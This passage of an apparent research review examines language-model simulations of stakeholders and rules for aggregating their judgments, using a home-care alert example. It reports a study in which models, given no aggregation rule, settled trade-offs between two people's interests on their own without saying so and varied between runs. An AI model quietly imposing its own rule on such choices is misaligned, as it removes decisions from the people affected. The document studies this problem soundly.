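When a system models thousands of people, the population as a whole has to be realistic, even if no single person's answers matter much. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, describe a failure they call persona collapse, in which models of different people give similar answers. They created 1,144 fictional people with 26 attributes each and had eight language models, acting as those people, answer a personality questionnaire and judge 131 moral scenarios. One model gave the middle answer on the questionnaire 84% of the time, and another gave the same answer for every person on 17 of the moral scenarios.

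Neither adding more fictional people nor following their descriptions more closely solved the problem. The models that best expressed their assigned personality traits exaggerated them, with differences between high and low scorers more than three times the size that psychologists call huge. A designer who checks only whether each model fits its description could therefore make the population less realistic.

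Models also rely on stereotypes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three language models with respondents to three US surveys. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. This pattern depends on the subject, since political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers to Xiao and colleagues' moral scenarios. In the home-care case, the stereotypes might instead concern family roles, such as an anxious daughter and a mother who wants to be left alone.

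Common remedies, such as telling the model to avoid stereotypes, adding a life story or sampling more randomly, weakened the correlations mainly by making the answers less stable. With one model, these methods reduced the consistency of repeated answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Bang and colleagues instead give each simulated person lasting differences in political interest, values and disagreements with their party. This produced more realistic correlations without reducing consistency. But the method draws the differences at random, so it can improve a simulated public without showing what a particular daughter thinks.

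### Conflicts that disappear in the models

Models that exaggerate the correlations between people's answers can hide a discursive dilemma, because majorities conflict when many people accept one premise and reject the other. Park and colleagues measured the average strength of the correlation between pairs of survey answers. It was 0.12 among real people, 0.36 among models given demographic facts, and 0.21 among models given interviews and surveys. To see how this could affect a vote, suppose that 68% of a large population accepts *p*, 68% accepts *q*, and the correlation between the two takes each of these values in turn.

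| Population | Correlation | Accept both premises | Majority on *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.12 | 48.9% | do not call |
| Models with interviews and surveys | 0.21 | 50.8% | call |
| Models with demographic facts | 0.36 | 54.1% | call |

Majorities of the modeled stakeholders support the call and both reasons for it, so premise voting and conclusion voting would both lead to a call. Comparing the two procedures would therefore not show the designer that the real people's majorities conflict, or that most real people oppose the call.

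If two premises are negatively correlated among people, models that exaggerate the correlation can show a conflict that the people do not have. With 73% support for each premise and a correlation of −0.12, 50.9% of people accept both. If the models have the same support for each premise but a correlation of −0.36, only 46.2% of them accept both, so a majority accepts each premise but only a minority accepts the two together.

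Models may also overstate how closely beliefs and actions are linked. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports that the link between believing misinformation and sharing it is far stronger in simulated respondents than in real people. A similar error in the home-care case would produce too few modeled people who, like the user, think the fall is serious but still oppose a call.

### A thousand models, two votes

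When many language models judge a fact, such as whether the fall is serious, a separate problem is that they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. For each of the 1,000 test items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

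The effective size of a panel is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. Suppose every judge's error has the same variance, *v*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *c*. The average error of *N* judges then has a variance of *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)/*N*. A panel of *M* independent judges would have a variance of *v*/*M*. Setting these equal gives

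*M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*).

In Kohli's test, *c* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. For 1,000 models with a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.5), which is just under 2. Ten such models have an effective size of 1.8, so the other 990 add only about 0.2. However many models the designer adds, the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*.

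Unanimity among the judges is weaker evidence than it looks because they tend to make the same errors. When all nine judges on one panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

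Asking one model repeatedly has the same limitation. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, voting converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. When the task was to make a rough numerical estimate, averaging reduced the error by only about 6%, because most of the error was common to all the samples. If the home-care assistant samples its modeled doctor 100 times, it learns the model's most common answer, which may still differ from the real doctor's.

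When votes give people a say, effective size is not a reason to count anyone less, even people whose models share errors, such as the user and her daughter. But shared errors can shift a whole modeled population's answers in the same direction, and modeling more people doesn't correct this. Peng and colleagues' studies had about 700 participants each on average, but they calculate that their twins' average answer to a question was only about as close to the true average as that of a random sample of ten people. A survey of a few dozen real people could therefore estimate a population's opinion better than hundreds of twins.

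### Verdicts without the person's reasons

Premise voting uses a model's predictions of a person's premises, while conclusion voting uses its prediction of their conclusion, so it matters which the model predicts better. No study appears to have compared real people with their models on premises, a conclusion and the connection rule together. Some indirect evidence suggests that conclusions are easier to predict. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 others. A policy opinion resembles a conclusion, though the other questions were not premises for those policies.

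*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) comes closest to testing both levels. The researchers asked 94 women in India how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreen products and why. They coded the explanations into seven kinds of reasons, such as price and trust in the product's claims, each of which could count for or against buying. Knowing a woman's reasons reduced the average error in predicting her rating from 0.86 to 0.63 points on a five-point scale.

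On 30 difficult cases, simulated reasons led to larger errors than no reasons at all. The average error was 1.28 points with the women's own reasons, 1.76 with no reasons and 2.28 with simulated ones. The simulated reasons often sounded plausible but repeated the product's selling points, even when the woman had rejected them. The study was small, and participants explained their ratings after giving them, so some of their own reasons may have been rationalizations.

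A modeled daughter could make the same mistake. If the prompt stresses that her mother asked for privacy, the model may cite privacy for that reason alone, even if the real daughter cares only about the injury. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the user will oppose a call but wrongly attributes the doctor's reason to her. The error doesn't affect conclusion voting, but under premise voting *p* loses its majority and the assistant does not call.

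Longer descriptions may not prevent this. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that detailed personas did not systematically improve simulated preferences. The simulated explanations also lacked the emotions and personal impressions that people often mentioned. Such feelings and impressions might explain the user's objection, for example if an earlier call led to an unwanted hospital stay.

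### Repairing a contradictory model

A language model playing a person does not always act as the same model predicts that person would. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three language models how traits such as age and openness would affect how much money a person entrusts to a stranger. The models then played 50 different people in a game where they made that choice. The median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. These were older and fairly small models, but the result is a reason for designers to test whether a model's predictions match its role-play.

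In the home-care case, the modeled user might accept *p* and *q* but reject *r*. An assistant that requires consistent input has to change at least one of these judgments, and changing any one of the three would make them consistent. The table shows the result of each change if the other two models keep their original judgments.

| Change to the modeled user | Her judgments on *p*, *q*, *r* | Premise voting | Conclusion voting |
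|---|---|---|---|
| Reject *q* | yes, no, no | call | do not call |
| Reject *p* | no, yes, no | do not call | do not call |
| Accept *r* | yes, yes, yes | call | call |

Each repair changes only one answer, so preferring the smallest change does not favor any of them. Whichever repair the assistant chooses, it replaces a judgment attributed to the user with its own, and this can determine whether the assistant calls. The last repair records her as supporting a call that she opposes in the model. The minisum rule can use the contradictory set without repairing it, but here it produces a tie between calling and not calling.

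The contradiction may also be real. People sometimes hold inconsistent views, and a faithful model would reproduce them. Or the user may reject the connection rule, in which case her three answers are consistent. The assistant can find out only by asking her. If it cannot reach her in time, it should at least record that it changed her answer, so that she can correct it later.

### Testing the models on real people

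To test all of this, a developer needs a sample of real people who answer the same questions as their models. For a range of falls, the developer could ask them about *p*, *q* and *r*, and whether they accept the connection rule, without letting the models see their answers. The developer can then compare complete judgment sets, check how often the real and modeled majorities conflict, and see whether premises or conclusions match better. Asking some people again a few weeks later would show how consistent their own answers are.

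Scores for single answers are not enough to show that a model matches people. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns that such scores can overestimate the match, and also compares the correlations between answers. The validation methods catalogued in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) include inspecting the models' explanations, but that is not enough either, because Pandey and Jajoo's simulated reasons would often have passed inspection.

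The developer also needs to know whether the models use information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues recommend comparing the models with a baseline that predicts the average answer for every person. Of the 52 studies they reviewed that put simulated answers to use, only six compared those answers with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline. The developer can also swap the predictions among people. If the answers predicted for one daughter fit other daughters just as well, the system has modeled how daughters answer in general, not how she answers.

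The developer can expose invented reasons by changing how they question the model. If the model gives different premises when asked for its conclusion first, at least some of its reasons probably depend on the verdict. Asking about *p*, *q* and *r* in separate sessions prevents the model from adjusting one answer to fit another, which makes contradictions easier to find. The developer should question real people in the same orders, since their reasons may shift too.

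In a sample of 400 people, the margin of error for a share near half is about five percentage points. That is too wide to tell whether a majority accepted both premises in the earlier example, where 48.9% of real people did. When results are this close, a developer should be cautious about treating the modeled majority as the real one.

A population sample gives little evidence of whether the model of one family's daughter is accurate. The assistant could instead ask the daughter, the user and the doctor about a few dozen hypothetical falls, fit the models to some of their answers and test them on the rest. The answers would also be useful directly, because a person's earlier answer to the same question predicts their view far better than a model does.

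## Who chooses the questions, the rule and the last word

Even with a perfect model of the daughter, someone has to choose the questions to ask it and the rule for combining its answers with those of the other models. Either choice can determine whether the assistant calls.

### Splitting and merging premises

In the original home-care case, premise voting leads to a call because *p* and *q* each win by two votes to one. If the designer replaces them with a single premise, "this is a serious emergency of the kind she agreed to share", only the daughter accepts it, so the assistant does not call. Merging all the premises turns the premise-based procedure into the conclusion-based one.

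Splitting a premise can have the same effect. Suppose a fall signals a serious health risk if it injured the user or was a symptom of an illness. The daughter fears an injury, while the user felt dizzy before falling and suspects an illness.

| Modeled stakeholder | The fall injured her | The fall was a symptom | *p*: serious health risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | yes | no | yes |
| User | no | yes | yes |
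| Doctor | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | yes |

If the assistant asks about *p*, it calls. If it asks about the two dangers separately, with everyone's judgments unchanged, both are voted down, so it treats the fall as harmless and does not call.

Splitting an "or" premise can only turn a "yes" into a "no", because a majority for either part is also a majority for the whole. Splitting an "and" premise can only do the reverse. A designer who wants a particular result can therefore tell which premises to split. A designer could also tilt the outcome unintentionally, for example by listing medical dangers one by one while asking about privacy as a whole.

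*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, although most members disagree. The chair drops that question and asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies that prices will rise. A different majority accepts each proposition, and together the two propositions imply the chair's conclusion.

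Requiring every agenda to settle the original question would not prevent this, as Dietrich had shown earlier in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems* (2006). In the home-care case, the assistant could ask whether the fall is serious and whether to call. Or it could ask whether the fall is serious and whether the answer to that question matches the answer to whether to call. Both agendas always settle whether to call. Under the first agenda, two of the three stakeholders vote against a call, so the assistant does not call. Under the second, the daughter and the user say that the fall is serious, and the daughter and the doctor say that the answers match, so the assistant calls.

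### Rules that resist the agenda setter

Dietrich (2016) defines three levels of protection against such changes and works out which rules provide them, among rules that give a complete and consistent result for every profile.

| Protection | What a change of agenda cannot reverse | Rules that provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A judgment on any proposition that is on both agendas | If the rule preserves unanimity, only dictatorships on richly connected agendas such as rankings |
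| Full | Also any judgment that follows from the accepted ones | Only dictatorships and rules that ignore the votes, once there are two or more questions |
| Focal | Any judgment, stated or implied, that everyone shares | If the rule preserves unanimity, only those that always adopt one of the submitted judgment sets |

Basic protection requires independence, because if the judgment on *p* depends on what else is on the agenda, someone can change it by adding or removing other questions. If one stakeholder is a dictator on a large agenda, that stakeholder is also a dictator on any smaller agenda the setter could have chosen from it. The home-care agenda by itself is not connected richly enough to force a dictatorship, but a dictatorship is forced if the designer could also have put the connection rule to a vote.

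Focal protection is easier to get. The average-voter rule provides it, because it always picks a judgment set that somebody submitted. Premise voting does not, since a designer who asks only about the three premises gets the bedroom camera switched on even though all three stakeholders oppose it. On almost every agenda, including the home-care one, only dictatorships provide both basic and focal protection while preserving unanimity. The exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and those whose propositions differ only in strength.

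In the 2006 paper, Dietrich suggests requiring independence only for the premises. Premise voting meets this requirement if the premises are logically independent, so adding a question about the heating could not change the judgment on *p*. But this protection applies only after someone has decided what counts as a premise, and splitting *p* changes that decision.

### When the AI writes the questions

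These results assume that people's own judgments stay the same whatever the agenda. Dietrich notes that if they changed, there would be further ways to manipulate the outcome. The assumption is doubtful for language models, whose answers can change with the wording of a question. The same system might also write the propositions, since Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn people's free-form comments into formal data such as a partial ranking. The theorems don't cover this translation, so we can only infer how much it adds to the agenda setter's power.

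Suppose the user once told the assistant, "Don't make a fuss if I fall." She could have meant that her falls are not serious, that she wants them kept private, or that even a serious fall does not justify a call. If the assistant records her as rejecting *p* and accepting *q*, *p* loses its majority and premise voting leads to no call. If it records her as accepting *p* and rejecting *q*, it calls. The way the assistant translates her remark into judgments therefore determines whether it calls, and both sets of modeled judgments look equally legitimate.

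Systems that rank options have a similar problem with near-duplicates. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first places. Conitzer and colleagues expect near-identical options to be common when an AI generates the candidate responses. They also point out that the problem badly affects the Borda count, a points system that some standard training methods implicitly use. Voting rules that satisfy a condition called independence of clones avoid the problem.

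A designer can poll modeled voters again more easily than a committee chair can poll real ones. The assistant could merge, split and reword its questions and check whether the action changes. If it does, the family should see the competing versions. Better still, the family could agree on the questions before any fall, and each member could propose additions.

### The last word on a particular question

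Letting the doctor decide *p* and the user decide *q* can lead to a decision that all three stakeholders oppose, as in the earlier example, even though this division seems right. The same conflict can arise with only two people.

| | *p*: serious health risk | *q*: respects her privacy | *r*: tell the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, who decides *p* | yes | no | no |
| User, who decides *q* | no | yes | no |
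| Result | yes | yes | yes |

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that the problem is general. They call a person decisive on a question if the group's answer always matches that person's. Their theorem covers connected agendas, in which any two propositions constrain each other, at least under suitable side assumptions. On such an agenda, no rule can work for every combination of members' judgments, always give consistent results, make two people decisive on at least one question each, and accept every proposition that all members accept.

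The home-care agenda is connected. For example, if *r* is false, *p* and *q* cannot both be true, though either can be true alone. The proof builds a profile like the one in the table, in which one rights-holder accepts *p*, the other accepts *q*, and everyone accepts not-*r*. Respecting both rights and the unanimous judgment would then mean accepting all three, which is a contradiction. The same problem arises if the rights go to separate groups, even if a group decides its question only when all its members agree.

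The name comes from the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 result about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with Sen's story of two men, Lewd and Prude, and the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd does. If each man decides about his own reading, society ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men rank Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle.

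### Ways out of the paradox

The conflict disappears if at least one person defers to the others on their questions. A doctor who adopts the user's view of her own privacy accepts *p*, *q* and therefore *r*, so the opposition to a call is no longer unanimous. A designer could produce this deference by telling the modeled doctor what the user meant before asking about *r*. That is reasonable if the real doctor would also defer, but otherwise the designer has removed the doctor's objection without answering it.

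Someone can also have no view on matters that belong to others. A doctor who accepts *p* and leaves *q* and *r* open cannot contradict the user's decision about *q*. An assistant that never asks the doctor about *q* and *r* ends up with the same record, even though the doctor may have a view on them.

Rights never clash with unanimous judgments if the rights concern unrelated matters, as they might if each person lived on their own island. The doctor's and the user's rights concern related matters, because a single call depends on both *p* and *q*. A designer could instead make the rights conditional, so that they lapse when they conflict with a unanimous judgment. The assistant would then stay silent, but it would need another rule to decide whether to give up *p* or *q*.

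The remaining option is to override the unanimous judgment. Sen defended this for preferences, and the usual argument is that some preferences are meddlesome, such as Prude's wish to control what Lewd reads. In the home-care case, the doctor opposes the call because of a view about the user's privacy, and the user opposes it because of a view about medicine. Neither objection rests on the question that the person making it is entitled to decide. Yet the user is hardly meddling when she objects to a call about her own body. If she has a right to the last word on anything, it may be on *r*. Some theorists also argue that Sen's condition misrepresents what a right is. A right to privacy might be better understood as the power to stop the assistant from calling than as the power to fix its official judgment on *q*.

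### Facts, values and the right to decide

Dietrich and List point out that the choice between rights and unanimity depends on why people have the rights. If a right protects someone's personal sphere, the question is how much individual liberty matters compared with democratic principles. If it reflects expertise about a fact, the question is which rule is more likely to give the correct answer.

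Suppose that *p* and *q* are independent factual premises, each 50% likely to be true before anyone answers, and that people make independent errors. The doctor is right 90% of the time about falls, the user is right 95% of the time about what she meant, and each is right 60% of the time about the other's question. Given the answers in the table, *p* is about 86% likely and *q* about 93% likely, so there is a 79% chance that both are true. The assistant should trust each person on the question they know best and call, even though both people oppose calling. If each person were instead right 70% of the time about everything, their conflicting answers would cancel out, leaving only a 25% chance that both premises are true. The unanimous "no" would then be the better guide.

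The judgment on *q* can involve both kinds of right. The user is the best witness to what she meant last month, though a clear written note could show that she has misremembered. But if the judgment concerns what she permits now, her answer settles the matter regardless of anyone's accuracy. A model of her cannot give that permission, so an assistant that respects her right should ask her whenever she can answer.

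### Language models that choose the rule themselves

A designer who doesn't specify an aggregation rule leaves the choice to the language model. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested what GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus do when given no rule. In each case, the model had to recommend one of five options that two people had rated. Half of the 2,000 cases used random ratings, and half used real film ratings. In 1,200 of the 2,000 cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating, the choice that protects the less satisfied person.

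In one case, option C received ratings of 1 and 9, and option D received 4 and 4. C had the higher total, and D had the higher minimum. When told to choose a reasonable method, GPT and Qwen recommended C, and Claude recommended D.

Each model answered every case under three kinds of instruction, for 18,000 responses in total. In one, the model had to make a recommendation, with no mention of how to combine the ratings. In another, it had to consult the user if reasonable methods disagreed. In the last, it could choose the method and had to give a brief explanation. The table covers the 1,200 cases where the two rules disagreed. Its last four rows show how often the model recommended the option with the highest total.

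| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an option, method not mentioned | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended an option, told to consult | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended an option, told to choose | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest total, random ratings, not mentioned | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Highest total, random ratings, told to choose | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
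| Highest total, film ratings, not mentioned | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Highest total, film ratings, told to choose | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Unless told to consult, the models nearly always settled the matter themselves, and their choices differed from one another. All three applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so lack of skill does not explain the differences. No model had a fixed policy either, since repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

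When instructed to consult, the models almost always explained which option each method favored and asked the user to choose. When both people had the same favorite, the models usually just recommended it, though Qwen did so only 83% of the time. But the user they asked was one of the two people affected. In the case above, that user had rated C at 1 and D at 4, so they had an obvious reason to choose the method that favored D.

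Du's cases involve numerical ratings, not connected judgments. It is still reasonable to infer that a home-care assistant given no rule would pick one without saying so, and might pick a different one after the next fall.

### Should the people affected choose, or experts?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the wider question of who should decide the norms that an AI system follows. If everyone knew which norms were correct, a developer would be justified in imposing them, but reasonable people disagree. Democratic approaches try to supply the missing justification by giving the people affected a say.

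One argument for this is that it leads to better results, because people know their own interests and large groups can be more accurate than a few specialists. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes vote against their interests, and that a panel of experts can also become more accurate by adding members. The appeal to accuracy also assumes that there are correct answers about values, which fits poorly with an argument that began from uncertainty about them.

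They find the argument from coercion more promising. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat imposes its developer's values on the user, but it coerces her only if she has no easy alternative. If she can use another assistant or go to the shop, the assistant resembles a supermarket that sells only vegan food. Experts could therefore answer the objection by ensuring that people can choose between systems with different norms. That answer is weaker for home care, because a woman on the floor cannot switch providers and her insurer may have paid for only one device.

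Experts can also appeal to methods designed for moral uncertainty, such as giving each moral theory a weight and choosing the action with the best weighted score. These methods need their own defense, and people may object that a calculation is the wrong kind of justification for restricting them. Steingrüber and Baum favor hybrids, such as asking the public which considerations matter and letting experts add any that are missing. In the home-care case, specialists could explain what each voting rule would lead to, including the unwanted camera, and the family could then choose.

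### A vote on how to vote

If the family chooses the rule, it needs a way to make that choice. A vote would need its own rule, which would also have to be chosen, and so on. Leaving the choice to experts does not solve this, since someone must select the experts and settle their disagreements. Steingrüber and Baum call the democratic version a bootstrapping problem. Any recognizably democratic procedure assumes norms such as equality, and people might reasonably reject those norms too.

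In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich tries to avoid the regress. He assumes that a group's own views about procedure should determine how it decides, because the group may refuse to cooperate with a procedure it considers wrong, and its members may know best what their situation requires. He proposes asking each person which procedure is right, applying each one to the group's actual opinions, and adopting the decision that results most often.

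In the original home-care case, suppose the daughter favors premise voting, the user favors a vote on the conclusion, and the doctor wants to decide *p* and leave *q* to the user. The daughter's procedure leads to a call. The other two do not, because the doctor rejects *p* and the user rejects *q*. The assistant therefore does not call, although no two people agree on a procedure.

This works only if people name the procedure they think is right, not the one that gets them what they want. Dietrich admits that the method is easy to manipulate, and in Bonnefon's experiments, people moved toward whichever procedure favored the employee. Asking about procedures before anyone knows the details of a fall would reduce the temptation to choose one for its outcome. Counting each person's procedure equally is itself a rule, and someone could reject the axioms Dietrich uses to defend it.

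Another test is whether any alternative would defeat a voting rule in a vote held under that rule. If none would, Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call the rule self-stable. Simple majority fails this test in a family of three if two members want to require unanimity. Some groups have no self-stable rule. A self-stable rule can also be unfair, since a dictatorship passes the test if the dictator wants to keep it.

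A developer could use data to choose the rule. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) randomly divide the evaluators into two groups, apply each candidate rule to both, and choose the rule whose two results differ least on average over many such divisions. For rankings, they measure the difference by counting the pairs of options that the two results put in opposite orders, plus half a point for each pair that either result leaves tied. They reason that a good rule's result should not depend on who happened to be asked. In their experiments, when the rankings were noisy estimates of a true order, the method chose the rule best suited to recovering that order.

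Three stakeholders are too few to split into two groups. With thousands of modeled stakeholders, the two groups could agree because they all run on the same language model and share its mistakes. A bad rule can also produce consistent results. If the assistant required unanimity for every "yes", two large groups would almost always both say "no". Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all options and all evaluators alike, which excludes the unanimity rule. But someone still has to decide which rules are acceptable and how to measure disagreement.

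The regress has no practical effect when every rule under serious consideration leads to the same action. An assistant can check for this before asking anyone about procedure.

### Who is on the list

Choosing the stakeholders can decide the outcome, just as choosing the questions can. Under conclusion voting, the original three stakeholders decide not to call. If the designer adds a son and a sister who share the daughter's judgments, the vote becomes three to two for calling. Under premise voting, the original three decide to call, but if the designer adds two nurses who share the doctor's judgments, *p* is defeated by three votes to two.

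Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone an AI system affects and discuss what to do when it isn't possible to ask them all. A developer can draw a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their votes. People could delegate question by question. If the user delegates *p* to the doctor, the doctor has two of the three votes on *p* and decides it alone. This deference avoids the liberal paradox, provided the assistant also updates the user's judgment on *r* to match.

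Equal votes are hard to defend when some people have much more to lose than others. The user may lose her privacy or her life, while the doctor may only lose some sleep. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers might also want to give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who have merely copied others. A formula such as DecompR's can favor whoever asks for the most. Weights based on what each person stands to lose seem fairer, but someone has to estimate the losses, and the user may reject an estimate that puts her safety above her privacy.

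An assistant's decision can affect people it hasn't modeled. A neighbor with a spare key may have to get up at night if the daughter calls for help, and a cleaner may be within range of the assistant's microphone. For small children and animals, whose views are hard to obtain, Conitzer and colleagues suggest dedicated representatives. Such a representative judges what is good for someone instead of predicting what they would say, so a developer can't test it by comparing its predictions with their answers. The neighbor and the cleaner can speak for themselves, but only if they know that the assistant makes decisions about them. With a record of whom it modeled and how much weight each person received, they could contest specific choices.
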